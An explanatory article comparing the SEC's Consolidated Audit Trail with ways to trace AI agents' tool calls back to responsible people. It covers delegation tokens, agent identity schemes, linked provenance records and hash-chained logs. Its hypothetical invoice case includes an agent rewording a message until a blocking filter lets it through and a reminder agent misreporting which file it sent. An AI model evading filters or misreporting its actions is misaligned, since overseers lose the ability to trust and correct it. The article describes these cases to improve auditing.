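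Cato cites the prosecution of Navinder Sarao, a British trader, as evidence that the culprits were caught. On the day of the crash, he used a program to place very large sell orders in stock-index futures, which he meant to cancel before anyone could trade with him. The regulators' report of September 2010 didn't mention him. US prosecutors charged him in April 2015, almost five years after the crash, and he pleaded guilty the following year. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

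Identifying the trader behind those orders was easier than recognising the orders as a crime, which took years. Sarao traded through a broker, and CME, the futures exchange, had been in touch with him about his orders by the day of the crash. But honest traders cancel orders all the time, and spoofing differs only in that the trader intends to cancel when placing the order. To prove this intent, prosecutors relied on patterns across many days of trading and on emails in which Sarao asked programmers to customise his software.

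Sarao's case is weak evidence that the old records worked well, given the five years it took. But the CAT wouldn't have helped much, because it doesn't cover futures and investigators already had his name. Records of an AI agent's tool calls could similarly give investigators a user's name without good evidence of what the user intended.

### Ten times the planned volume

The CAT has collected far more data than its designers expected. Their 2016 plan assumed 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion over a year of 252 trading days. In an April 2026 concept release asking the public whether and how to change the CAT, the SEC reported 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024.

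Options account for much of the growth. A single share can have hundreds of options, with different prices and expiry dates, and a market maker may revise its quotes on all of them whenever the share price moves. SEC staff calculated that the median number of options quotes per day rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to about 243.8 billion in March 2025. Exchanges now want to stay open longer, which would probably add to the growth.

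| | Yearly cost of running the CAT |
|---|---|
| SEC's estimate in 2016 | About $55.8 million |
| Budget first approved for 2025 | Over $248 million |
| Budget for 2026 | About $156 million |

These figures leave out what brokers spend on their own reporting systems. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said in 2025 that the costs had "ballooned beyond belief". They had exceeded the estimate more than fourfold, but volume had grown more than tenfold, so each event cost less to handle than the planners had assumed.

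Better Markets considers even $248 million cheap compared with the securities industry's pre-tax income of over $75 billion in 2024, and with the harm from fraud. It puts that harm at more than $750 million by multiplying the 202 securities and investment fraud cases in which US courts sentenced offenders in 2025 by the median loss of about $3.7 million. The comparison with fraud is too generous to the CAT, because much investment fraud consists of lying to people about where their money is, and order data reveals little about that. It would be fairer to count only the fraud that the CAT helps to catch or deter, but nobody has a good figure for it. Williams, Chen and Zhen together made about $50 million over six years, a fifth of the CAT's 2025 budget. But if the CAT deters front-running, there will be fewer cases to catch.

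Most of the savings the SEC has described come from having the CAT do less. In September 2025 the SEC let the exchanges and FINRA scale back several requirements, and the changes it approved in March 2026 reduced processing and storage. The new three-year limit on keeping data replaced the original plan's six-year minimum.

The shorter retention saves storage but could hurt investigations. Better Markets points out that the SEC generally has five years to bring a securities fraud case, so the CAT's records can now be deleted while a case is still possible. If a trader like Williams went unnoticed for six years, the CAT might hold only the second half of the trades. Investigators would have to piece the rest together from brokers' files and blue sheets, as they did before.

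### Collecting everyone's orders

Many of the CAT's opponents object to the government holding a record of every investor's orders at all, whatever the cost. That objection is harder to deal with than complaints about cost.

They worry partly about theft. Randall reports that the head of the American Securities Association, a trade group that has led the industry's opposition, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". Cato cites a March 2025 report by the SEC's inspector general, which found "elevated" risks of unauthorised disclosure and misuse. The access rights of 28 people didn't match what the SEC had approved for them, and on four occasions users could extract more data than the rules allowed. These were control failures rather than thefts, but hackers did break into the SEC's filing system in 2016, and traders later used the stolen information.

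The other part is legal. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. The government usually needs a specific reason to suspect someone before it searches their papers, but the CAT collects the orders of millions of people whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

Its defenders rely on the third-party doctrine. Under a test from *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Fourth Amendment protects information only if a person actually expects it to stay private and society accepts that expectation as reasonable. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people have no such expectation about bank records, because they voluntarily gave the information to the bank. Better Markets argues that a share order is no more sensitive than a bank record, and that an investor has to disclose it to a broker anyway.

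Cato replies that the doctrine is out of date because the government had no practical means of gathering records on this scale when the court developed it. It quotes two justices who voted to uphold bank reporting rules in 1974 but warned that a significant extension of those rules would raise difficult constitutional questions. Cato also argues that forcing people to hand over records that may incriminate them could violate the Fifth Amendment, and that orders for shares in companies or funds tied to a cause could reveal an investor's associations, which the First Amendment protects.

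Better Markets probably has the stronger Fourth Amendment argument under existing precedent. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the doctrine to a phone company's records of where a customer had been, but it left *Miller* in place, and an order to buy shares is much more like a bank record than a location record. A court could still reasonably decide that *Miller* doesn't settle the question, because the government in that case had subpoenaed the records of one man it was already investigating, whereas the CAT collects orders from all investors.

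Cato proposes that the SEC go to a court whenever it needs data for a particular investigation. This would have worked reasonably well against Chen and Zhen if someone had already become suspicious of the jump in SigmaTron's share price. It would have worked less well against Williams, who traded in hundreds of companies and was detected because his orders matched a stranger's. Without data on both of them, the SEC would probably have had little evidence to support a request to the court.

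### Why the SEC removed the names

As a compromise, the SEC kept the order records but removed the personal details, so that a thief who copied the database would learn less about the people in it.

Better Markets thinks removing the names from the CAT was a mistake. It argues that hackers can still get investors' personal details from banks and brokers, so the change slows investigators without removing the danger. It would have preferred stronger encryption. According to Better Markets, the SEC acknowledged that stronger encryption could address the problem but rejected it because of the possible cost to the industry.

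The point about hackers is weaker than it sounds, because a thief who broke into the old CAT might have got the names of nearly every broker's customers, rather than just one broker's. Removing the names does hinder investigators, but how much depends on how quickly brokers answer requests for them. The automated request system that the SEC has urged would remove much of this disadvantage. The Chen and Zhen case isn't a good test, because when the SEC investigated them, the CAT still held many of the names it had already collected.

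Removing names did not satisfy people who object to the collection itself. Five months after the SEC made the change permanent, Cato still complained in its letter that every record carries an identifier the authorities could use to track an investor. Cato is right, because the two-stage customer code exists so that regulators can follow one person across brokers. A version that prevented this would be useless to them.

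### The courts and the SEC's takeover

The CAT's opponents have had more success in court over its funding than over privacy. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged how the SEC had divided the CAT's costs, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the arrangement. Among other things, the court found that the SEC hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their whole share on to brokers. That September, the exchanges and FINRA proposed a revised funding model, which the SEC approved in March 2026.

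The constitutional challenge has been slower. Two investors and a conservative policy group sued the SEC in federal court in Texas in April 2024. The CAT kept collecting orders, and in June 2026 Cato was still urging the courts to stop it.

Comments on the concept release closed that month. On 11 August, Atkins said the SEC was set to rescind the rule that created the CAT, change how it is funded and consider whether the agency had the resources to take over its oversight (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). The formal proposal followed in November and would fund the CAT with money Congress gives the SEC.

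Much of the industry likes the idea. Legis1 lists FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe among those that had supported funding from Congress. SIFMA, the main trade association for brokers and investment banks, had supported it too. Its paper *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the present arrangement for insular decisions and cost overruns. Brokers would stop paying CAT fees but might still bear some of the cost, because Congress offsets the SEC's budget with fees on share sales.

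Randall reports that the proposal would cut more than $100 million a year from operating costs. It is unclear how much of that saving would be new, since the budget had already fallen by about $92 million between 2025 and 2026 and firms would still report substantially the same data.

The proposal also does little to address the privacy objections. Orders would still arrive without names, but the government would own the database outright, and the SEC, whose inspector general had found fault with its access controls, would be in charge. SIFMA has suggested that FINRA CAT could keep running the system for the SEC.

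## Tying an agent to an accountable person

Dana's broker checked her identity before she could trade, and each of her orders carried a code that linked it to her account. To trace an agent's actions in the same way, someone has to know who its user is, and the agent's credential has to carry a reference to that user through every hand-off. Engineers have made more progress on the reference than on the identity check because many companies already use a login standard that can carry the reference.

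### One identity or two

The OAuth standard lets someone give an app access to, say, a calendar without handing over a password. A login server issues the app an access token, usually a signed piece of data, and the app presents it to the calendar service. An agent can get a token the same way.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An agent that impersonates its user presents a token that identifies only the user, so the service cannot tell the two apart. Under delegation, the token identifies both the agent and the user. Impersonation in this sense need not be fraudulent. A company may choose it because it works with services that cannot record an agent's identity.

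In the case of the leaked customer list, an email service that received an impersonation token would record that the employee sent the list. With a delegation token, it could record that a particular agent sent the list on the employee's behalf. Identifying the agent is fairer to the employee and lets the company block the agent without locking the employee out of email.

### Three hops from an invoice to an email

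In a token exchange, a program gives the login server a token it already has and gets back a new one for the next step. Suppose the company's agents send email through a mail connector, an ordinary program that passes their messages to the email service. The invoice reminder then takes three exchanges:

1. The invoice agent sends the login server the employee's token and a token of its own. The server checks both and issues a new token with the employee in the "sub" (subject) field and the invoice agent in the "act" (actor) field.
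2. The invoice agent hands the task and this token to its sub-agent, the reminder agent. The reminder agent exchanges the token, adding its own. The employee stays in "sub", the reminder agent becomes the current actor, and the invoice agent moves one level down.
3. The reminder agent calls the mail connector, which makes a third exchange to get a token that the email service will accept.

With invented names, and without the expiry time and signature, the last token looks like this:

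```
{
  "iss": "login.company.example",
  "aud": "email-service.example",
  "sub": "employee-417",
  "scope": "email.send",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-connector",
    "act": {
      "sub": "reminder-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outer "sub" identifies the person whose authority all the programs are using. The outermost "act" identifies the program now calling the email service, and the innermost identifies the earliest agent in the chain. The email service can therefore log all four parties, even though it has never dealt with the invoice agent. In the stock market, by contrast, FINRA CAT has to assemble the chain the next day from each firm's separate report.

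The nested agents are earlier actors, listed only for the record. Jones and colleagues forbid a service to consider them when it decides whether to allow a request. For example, the email service may refuse a request from the mail connector, but it may not do so because it distrusts the invoice agent two levels down.

A company can also lose the chain even when it uses token exchange. The actor's own token is optional, and if the reminder agent leaves it out, the result is an impersonation token. Even when the agent includes it, the login server may issue a token without the "act" field. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the specification has no common rules for preserving or validating a chain over several exchanges. It proposes six sets of rules, which differ in how much of the chain each party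 discloses.

Engineers don't yet fill in the fields consistently either. If one agent exchanges its token twice, perhaps to narrow its permissions, some servers list the agent twice, and a reader can't tell whether two copies of the agent were involved. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a design that puts the user in "sub", but its sample token puts the agent there and lists the user elsewhere, so an investigator who relied on "sub" to find the responsible person would find the agent instead.

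Cancelling a permission can also be hard because an exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If the employee withdraws the invoice agent's access, the mail connector's token may keep working until it expires. This is a good reason to issue tokens that last minutes rather than months.

This would have given the company the names of the employee and both agents straight away, but it would not have prevented the leak.

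### What the competing proposals prove

Token exchange works only if the login server can identify the employee and the email service trusts the login server. Several other proposals deal with agents that visit websites or shops where neither condition holds.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier with information that other parties can look up. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) treats this agent ID separately from "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to a legal person. The separation is useful because a service could recognise a misbehaving agent by its ID and block it without learning whose it was.

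*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues including Chan, proposes linking an agent to its user with three tokens. The first comes from a login provider and identifies the user. The second describes the agent. In the third, the user authorises that agent to do certain things. A service that receives all three can check that this user gave this agent this permission.

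In a later paper for the OpenID Foundation, published in October 2025, South concludes that existing standards are adequate for simple cases, such as a company's agents working on the company's own systems, but much less adequate when agents cross company boundaries or delegate further. The paper doesn't define a new credential, and the OpenID Foundation (2026) has since described it as a call to action.

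Workload identity comes from cloud computing, where a "workload" is a running program. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* describes SPIFFE, the most established version. The program presents evidence about its code and the machine it runs on to an identity service, which checks the evidence and issues a short-lived identity document. A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the internet's technical standards, is extending the idea to programs that work across several systems. Kühlewind and Birkholz apply workload identity to agents and tie each credential to a secret key that the program generates and keeps, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it.

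Signed web requests are simpler. A company that operates a shopping agent publishes a public key and signs each of the agent's requests with the matching private key. Any website can then check the signature. Another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is standardising this method. The signature usually identifies only the operator, so a shop learns which company's agent is visiting but not which customer sent it.

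A signed payment mandate records what the user agreed to. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, a user who is present signs the exact basket and price, while one who will be away signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which Forkast's *What Is Agent Identity* dates to October 2025, uses cryptography to verify the agents that make payments.

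| Proposal | Who issues the credential | What it proves | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | The deployer, in the simplest version | Which instance is acting | Anyone with access to the ID's records |
| Authenticated delegation | Login provider for the user's token, the user for the permission | This user gave this agent this permission | Services that trust the login provider |
| Delegated OAuth token (OpenID Foundation's paper) | The company's login server | Which user and which agent | Services that trust that server |
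| Workload identity | The deployer's identity service | Which program is running, and where | The deployer's systems and partners that accept its keys |
| Signed web request | The agent's operator | Which operator's software sent the request | Any website |
| Signed payment mandate | The user, with the shop also signing the basket | What the user agreed to buy, or within what limits | Shop, card network and bank |

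The payment mandate comes closest to the evidence that Dana lacked when she complained about the 900 shares. A signed instruction with a limit would show whether the agent had exceeded her wishes. A mandate works best for purchases, where the price and the items are easy to write down. An instruction such as "chase the unpaid invoice" is much harder to turn into conditions that a machine can check.

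A shop might also use these credentials together, using the web signature to recognise the operator and the mandate to check the purchase. But a signature only proves that whoever signed had the key. The key can be traced to a person only if somebody has checked that person's identity.

### Who has checked the person?

An agent provider that charges for its service can use payment details to link an agent to a person. This costs little because the bank has usually checked the cardholder's identity already, and the provider only has to record which card paid. But the provider may not know whether the cardholder is using the account, and an investigator may need a court order to get the cardholder's name from the bank. Prepaid and stolen cards weaken the link further. Requiring a card also excludes people without bank accounts and does not identify users of free services.

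Identity documents give stronger evidence, especially if the provider compares the photograph with the user's face. In 2025 OpenAI began asking some developers for government ID before giving them access to its more advanced models. Such checks cost more, and the provider or a contractor then holds passport images that thieves may target. The checks also exclude many more people. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official ID, and others who have one may reasonably refuse to show it to a chatbot company.

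The employer's directory is probably the best source for identifying the person responsible for an agent used at work. The employer has already checked its staff, keeps the list up to date for its own reasons, and can connect it to the login server at little extra cost. Outsiders see only the company and depend on it to name the employee involved. This resembles the arrangement between Alder and the SEC's investigators, except that most employers have no regulator to make them answer.

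An organisation can also identify itself through an official register. GLEIF, the foundation that oversees legal entity identifiers, offers a digitally signed version of them that can show who is entitled to act for a company. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF among the bodies building trust systems for agents. A registered company is easier to sue than an anonymous account, though a shell company with no assets may not be worth suing. The identifier's fees and annual renewals put off small firms, and informal groups can't register at all. Few of the US companies in the CAT had a legal entity identifier, so a service that required one would turn away most businesses.

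Payment details seem adequate for identifying people whose agents do ordinary consumer tasks. Demanding a passport to book a restaurant table, for example, would be excessive. Identity documents seem necessary only for agents that can move large sums or do serious damage. Any of these checks will lead to the wrong person if someone uses a borrowed or stolen identity.

### Teams, leavers and many copies

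The invoice case is convenient because one employee made one request. Many companies run agents that don't fit this pattern.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) describes agents that act for many users at once. If an accounts team shares such an agent, the company can still get a separate token for each request, with the requester named in the "sub" field. This fails when the agent runs on a schedule. Nobody requests the reminders that go out every Monday at 6 a.m., so the company needs a named owner for the job. It may also fail if the agent has a shared memory. Something it learned while working for one colleague could lead it to leak a file while working for another, and the token would name the second colleague.

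*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that a team rushed into use on an existing service account. Within two weeks it has placed orders without competitive bidding and changed suppliers' bank details, and no named person is responsible for it. An agent can also end up with no responsible person when its owner leaves the company. Disabling the owner's account should stop the agent from getting new tokens in that person's name, but an agent with its own service credential keeps working.

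To prevent this, Infosys recommends registering each agent's purpose, owner, permitted tools and risk level, and having a human approve the entry before the agent goes into use. A company could connect the registry to its personnel system, so that an agent stops when its owner leaves unless somebody else accepts it. The registry should keep past owners and their dates, because a complaint may concern something that happened under one of them. Automatically passing a leaver's agents to their manager would be easier but less useful, because a manager who inherits many agents at once is unlikely to know what most of them do.

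It can also be hard to tell which running copy of an agent caused harm. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that OAuth's designers have not always distinguished between a piece of software and one running instance of it. Suppose the company starts 400 copies of the reminder agent at the end of the month, and one of them sends out the customer list. If all 400 share an identity, the company can't tell from the token which copy sent it. The company may then be unable to find the instructions that copy received or the files it opened.

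An article for the Cloud Security Alliance suggests giving each agent instance its own cryptographic identity when it starts, with permissions only for its task. The company must also record which instance held which identity, because the credential may have expired long before a customer complains.

Short-lived sub-agents need the same treatment, but a human can't approve each one. A sub-agent that exists for twenty seconds has to get its identity automatically, so in practice the human approves the main agent and limits which sub-agents it may start. Kühlewind and Birkholz require a sub-agent to have narrower permissions than its parent and to pass the chain on with every outgoing call.

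This is harder when the sub-agent belongs to another company. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, describes an agent from one company that hands work to a second company's agent, which calls a third's. No human chose the combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part. Srinivasan wants every agent in such a chain to have a verifiable identity tied to its developer. That would help a court decide which company's software failed. But an agent's developer is often not its user, so a victim would still need the rest of the chain to find the user.

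### Standards and adoption in late 2026

Token exchange has been a published standard since 2020, but most of the work to adapt it to agents is still at the proposal stage. The rules from Prasad and colleagues and the architecture from Kühlewind and Birkholz are both internet drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after six months unless renewed. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) is also an internet draft. It proposes a consistent way to show whether an actor is an AI agent or some other kind of program.

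The IETF's OAuth group held a series of extra meetings in September. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes one about binding tokens to secret keys so that a stolen token can't be used without the key. Identifying agents came up repeatedly at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November, which included an exploratory session on tracing delegation.

NIST has moved slowly too. It published its concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, received more than 600 formal responses, which it has since summarized. But in November its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, still called the project "potential" on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI). In September, NIST (2026) did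 finish its guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse.

The planned project covers companies' own agents. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project isn't aimed at outside agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones a victim would find hardest to trace. In August, NIST acknowledged that consumer agents were the harder problem, since a business has little or no control over a customer's agent. It said the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, was still at an early stage in its efforts to bind agents' credentials to their users' identities. It also warned that people will keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is just as easy.

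Reliable figures on adoption are scarce. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that some cloud-based agents now sign their web traffic, while others work inside the user's own browser or app and may look exactly like the user. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human, limit them to what that human had delegated, and challenge them afterwards. The US government has no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, quoted in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

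### Does a service need to know who the user is?

Some specialists doubt that services should identify users at all. Flanagan argues that a service can verify that an agent is authorized to act without knowing who authorized it. In Flanagan's example, a user asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping secret from their employer. The airline needs a valid booking and a payment. If the agent used the same identifier with the airline, a clinic and a recruiter, somebody could link the user's dealings with all three.

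This seems right for deciding whether to accept a request. Knowing that the reminder agent works for a real person in accounts doesn't show that this person is allowed to send out the customer list. A permission to email only customers with overdue invoices, and to attach only the invoice, would have protected the customers better than any amount of identification.

But the sub-agent that leaked the list had proof of authority, so a service that required only that proof would have accepted the message and been unable to help anyone trace its source. Companies can't foresee everything an agent might do with its permissions, so they will keep granting some that turn out to be too broad. When that happens, someone has to be able to find the person responsible.

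The service doesn't have to know who the user is, as long as someone else can identify them. For example, an exchange never learns Dana's name, but an investigator with a good reason can get it from her broker. Tokens can work the same way, since Jones and colleagues let the login server identify the user by a pseudonym. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different code for each service when nobody needs to link a user's activity across services, which would stop the airline and the clinic from matching their records. Anonymous credentials can reveal even less about the user.

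Whoever holds the user's name must still have it when an investigator asks, and must be willing to hand it over. Alder can lose its licence if it refuses, whereas the operator of an agent usually risks much less by refusing. A bank could reasonably accept agents only from operators that have agreed to identify a user after a serious incident, while a shop selling cinema tickets could require only payment up front.

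Services also need protection from agents that carry no credential of their own. Loosemore recommends safeguards on the agent's actions, such as a spending cap, a new confirmation from the customer before any irreversible action, and a way to undo what the agent did.

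## Recording, linking and sealing tool calls

The delegation token in the invoice case expires within minutes, but the customer doesn't phone until the next morning. By then the company can trace the email only if a record of it leads back to the employee's request. An ordinary log entry might show that an email went out at 9:14. A provenance record also shows who caused it, under what authority and after which earlier event. A linked set of these records forms an audit trail.

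The internet draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz, now in its second version, describes how users, agents and services in different organisations could each keep records that can be linked to work out afterwards what happened. It doesn't cover using the records to stop an agent mid-task. In one of its examples, a user asks their agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents went wrong, and so doesn't know whom to ask for a refund.

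### Four types of record

| Record | What it holds | Who writes it | Invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, model responses, approvals, refusals and conversations between agents | The user's side, such as a chat program | The employee asks for the unpaid invoice to be chased |
| Action | A tool call, its target and the permission behind it | The agent, or the service where the call took effect | The sub-agent opens a file or sends an email |
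| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, how much and until when | The agent that gives it | The invoice agent lets the reminder agent send email |
| Authorisation transition | Permissions before and after a change, what triggered it and who was responsible | No fixed writer | The reminder agent's permission expires at 9:30 |

The company's login server seems the natural system to record authorisation transitions, since it issues the tokens. These records matter because permissions change. If the IT department closes off the shared drive in a routine clean-up on the afternoon of the leak, anyone who inspects the settings the next day will conclude that the reminder agent couldn't have opened the spreadsheet. Replaying the recorded changes in order shows what the agent could do at 9:14.

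The draft isn't entirely consistent about who writes action records. In its overview, agents write them and services keep separate records of their own. But its definition places an action record at the boundary where the call took effect, which for an email is the email service. An investigator will want both the agent's and the service's records, because they may conflict.

When the agent's record and the service's record differ, the service's is normally better evidence, because the agent's record is its own account of the behaviour being investigated. If the model confused two files, or an attacker has taken over the agent, the agent's record may contain the same error as the action. An email service, by contrast, records the message that actually arrived. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore treat the agent as untrusted. They also want whatever stores and signs the records to be separate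 from the agent, since outsiders have little reason to accept a log that an agent keeps about itself.

The email service still has no access to the task, and it copies the user's identity from the token, including any mistake in that identity. Unlike a broker, the service usually has no duty to record anything, and the draft offers no solution for services that refuse to keep records.

### The invoice case as linked records

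In a simplified format with invented names, the email service's record might look like this:

```
{
  "event_id": "svc-1",
  "trace_id": "run-88",
  "parent_id": "act-3",
  "time": "09:14:07",
  "actor": "reminder-agent",
  "on_behalf_of": "employee-417",
  "delegation_chain":
    ["employee-417", "invoice-agent", "reminder-agent"],
  "action": "send_email",
  "attachment": "customers.xlsx"
}
```

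The trace ID is the same on every record of this run, and the parent ID points to the event that led directly to this one. The "on_behalf_of" field corresponds to "sub" in the delegation token, and "actor" corresponds to the outermost "act". Agents would send these values with each request, either in extra web headers or inside the token.

The records below show the whole run except for the mail connector and the authorisation transitions. Every record has the trace ID run-88, and every record after the first has employee-417 in the "on_behalf_of" field.

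| ID | Parent | Written by | Actor | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| int-1 | None | Chat program | employee-417 | Asks the invoice agent to chase invoice 2208 |
| act-1 | int-1 | Accounting system | invoice-agent | Reads invoice 2208 |
| del-1 | act-1 | Invoice agent | invoice-agent | Lets the reminder agent read the shared drive and send email until 9:30 |
| act-2 | del-1 | Shared drive | reminder-agent | Opens customers.xlsx |
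| act-3 | act-2 | Reminder agent | reminder-agent | Reports sending a reminder with invoice 2208 attached |
| svc-1 | act-3 | Email service | reminder-agent | Accepts a reminder with customers.xlsx attached |

When the customer complains, the company finds svc-1 by its time and recipient, then follows the parent IDs from svc-1 through act-3, act-2, del-1 and act-1 to int-1, which belongs to employee-417.

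The parent IDs serve the same purpose as the codes that brokers pass along with an order. But each run gets its trace ID at the start and every participant copies it, so no central body has to join the records the way FINRA CAT does. However, one careless participant can break the trail for everyone after it.

The records also help distinguish between possible explanations for the leak. The employee asked only for a reminder, and the reminder agent opened the spreadsheet on its own. Somebody had let it read the entire drive, which also points to careless deployment. Act-3 contradicts svc-1 about the attachment, so the reminder agent either misreported what it sent or didn't know.

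### Deleting one delegation record

Suppose del-1 is missing, perhaps because the invoice agent's software crashed before saving it. An investigator who starts from svc-1 can then trace the records back only to act-2, whose parent is del-1.

In the full format, this is only a nuisance, because the email service's record still lists employee-417 and a search for run-88 still finds the original request. But the company loses the evidence of what access the invoice agent gave the reminder agent. If the invoice agent allowed access only to one customer's folder, the reminder agent exceeded its authority. If it allowed access to the whole drive, the fault lies further up the delegation chain. An authorisation transition record might settle this. Without one, the company can identify the right employee but can't tell which agent went wrong. The delegation chain in svc-1 is also harder to check,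 since the hand-off it lists no longer has its own record.

Deleting del-1 does more damage in a simpler log, where each record contains only its ID, its parent and the program that acted. The remaining records then show that a reminder agent opened a file and sent an email, but not why.

Nian and colleagues have a measure for this, attribution completeness (AC), which is the fraction of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain of responsibility:

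```
AC = actions with a fully recovered chain / all actions
```

Suppose the company keeps only the simpler log, and its agents made ten tool calls that morning. Three calls belong to the invoice run: reading the invoice, opening the spreadsheet and sending the email. Of the other seven, six can be traced to a person and one comes from a scheduled job that nobody owns. With del-1, AC is (3 + 6)/10, or 90%. Without it, reading the invoice is the only call in the run that can be traced to the employee, so AC falls to (1 + 6)/10, or 70%.

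They also measure the average length of the recovered chains. If each person or program counts as one link, the three calls in the invoice run have chains of 2, 3 and 3 links, an average of about 2.7. After the deletion, the chains have 2, 1 and 1 links, an average of about 1.3.

A high AC score can be misleading because AC gives opening an invoice the same weight as leaking a customer list. A company could score 99% and still be unable to explain the one action that drew a complaint. The true number of actions is also hard to know. If the reminder agent made an eleventh call that nobody recorded, a company counting from its own log would still get 90%. It would have to compare its log with the services' records to notice the missing call.

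### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues think an audit has to establish five things, including the person responsible. They require all five, so a company can't make up for a missing chain of responsibility with very detailed records of each email.

| Condition | Question | How the invoice log could fail | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It records the email but not the attachment | Share of relevant actions recorded; share of required fields that survive |
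| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits an earlier attempt that a filter blocked | Share of phases recorded; total amount missing |
| Policy checkability | Did it break a rule? | It omits whether the file was confidential | Share of rules that the log can decide; time from violation to verdict |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It lacks del-1 | Attribution completeness; average chain length |
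| Evidence integrity | Can we trust the evidence? | An administrator can edit it unnoticed | Strength of protection; time needed to verify it |

Lifecycle coverage is easy to neglect. If a filter blocked the reminder and the agent reworded it until it got through, the reminder would look like an ordinary email in a log that holds only the final call. Even a careful log can be ambiguous, because a missing approval could mean either that nobody approved the email or that nobody recorded the approval. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this, but Nian and colleagues regard it as an open problem.

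A run counts as auditable if its scores on the main measures meet thresholds that depend on the deployment. Varying the thresholds is sensible, since a restaurant booking needs less evidence than a bank transfer, but outsiders learn little from the label "auditable" unless the company also discloses its thresholds.

Whether an auditor can check a policy depends on what the log records. For example, a company may forbid its agents to send confidential files to anyone outside the company. To check the leaked email against this rule, an auditor needs to know the recipient, the attachment and whether the file was marked confidential. If the log doesn't include that marking, the auditor can't reach a verdict.

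Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule π requires, and let *S* be the steps in the run whose records could help decide it. If some field in *F* is missing from the records of every step in *S*, then π(log) = ⊥, where ⊥ means "undecidable". Recording more emails doesn't help, because each new record lacks the same field. Every other rule that requires the missing field, such as a ban on sub-agents opening confidential files, is also undecidable. If a company has ten rules and four of them need the marking, it can decide only six from its log.

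As the paper acknowledges, the proposition isn't deep. It follows almost directly from calling a field "required", and a practical checker could do slightly better, since an email to a colleague obeys the example rule whether or not the file is confidential. The proposition is still useful to anyone designing a log. Companies usually choose their log fields before they've had an incident, and adding a field later won't repair the old records. They would do better to write the rules first and use them to decide which fields to keep.

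### Sealing the records

A log that meets the other conditions may still be worthless if someone has quietly edited it. Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographic protection for records. They also reported 617 security findings in six prominent open-source projects, which suggests that many agent systems lack the basic security that an audit depends on.

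**Hash chains.** A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a changed comma gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody has a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the current record and the hash before it:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || record_i)
```

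H is the hash function, || means joining two pieces of text, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. For the invoice run this gives:

```
h_1 = H(h_0 || int-1)
h_2 = H(h_1 || act-1)
h_3 = H(h_2 || del-1)
h_4 = H(h_3 || act-2)
h_5 = H(h_4 || act-3)
h_6 = H(h_5 || svc-1)
```

Suppose an administrator edits del-1 to hide that the reminder agent had access to the whole drive. This changes h_3, and therefore h_4, h_5 and h_6. Anyone who noted the original h_6 can recompute the chain and see that something has changed. Deleting or moving del-1 has the same effect.

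But an administrator who controls the log can also recompute every hash from h_3 onwards, producing a new chain with no visible fault. The chain proves tampering only to someone who holds an earlier hash that the administrator can't change. That person also needs to know how long the chain was, because if the administrator cuts off svc-1, the remaining five records still form a valid chain.

A digital signature makes it harder to replace the chain. The recorder signs h_6 with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An administrator without the private key can't sign an altered chain. Where agents sign their own records, Kühlewind and Birkholz forbid long-lived shared keys.

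A signature proves that someone with the key approved this exact content, but it can't prove that the signer was honest or approved no other version. If the company holds the key, it can alter del-1, rebuild the chain and sign it again.

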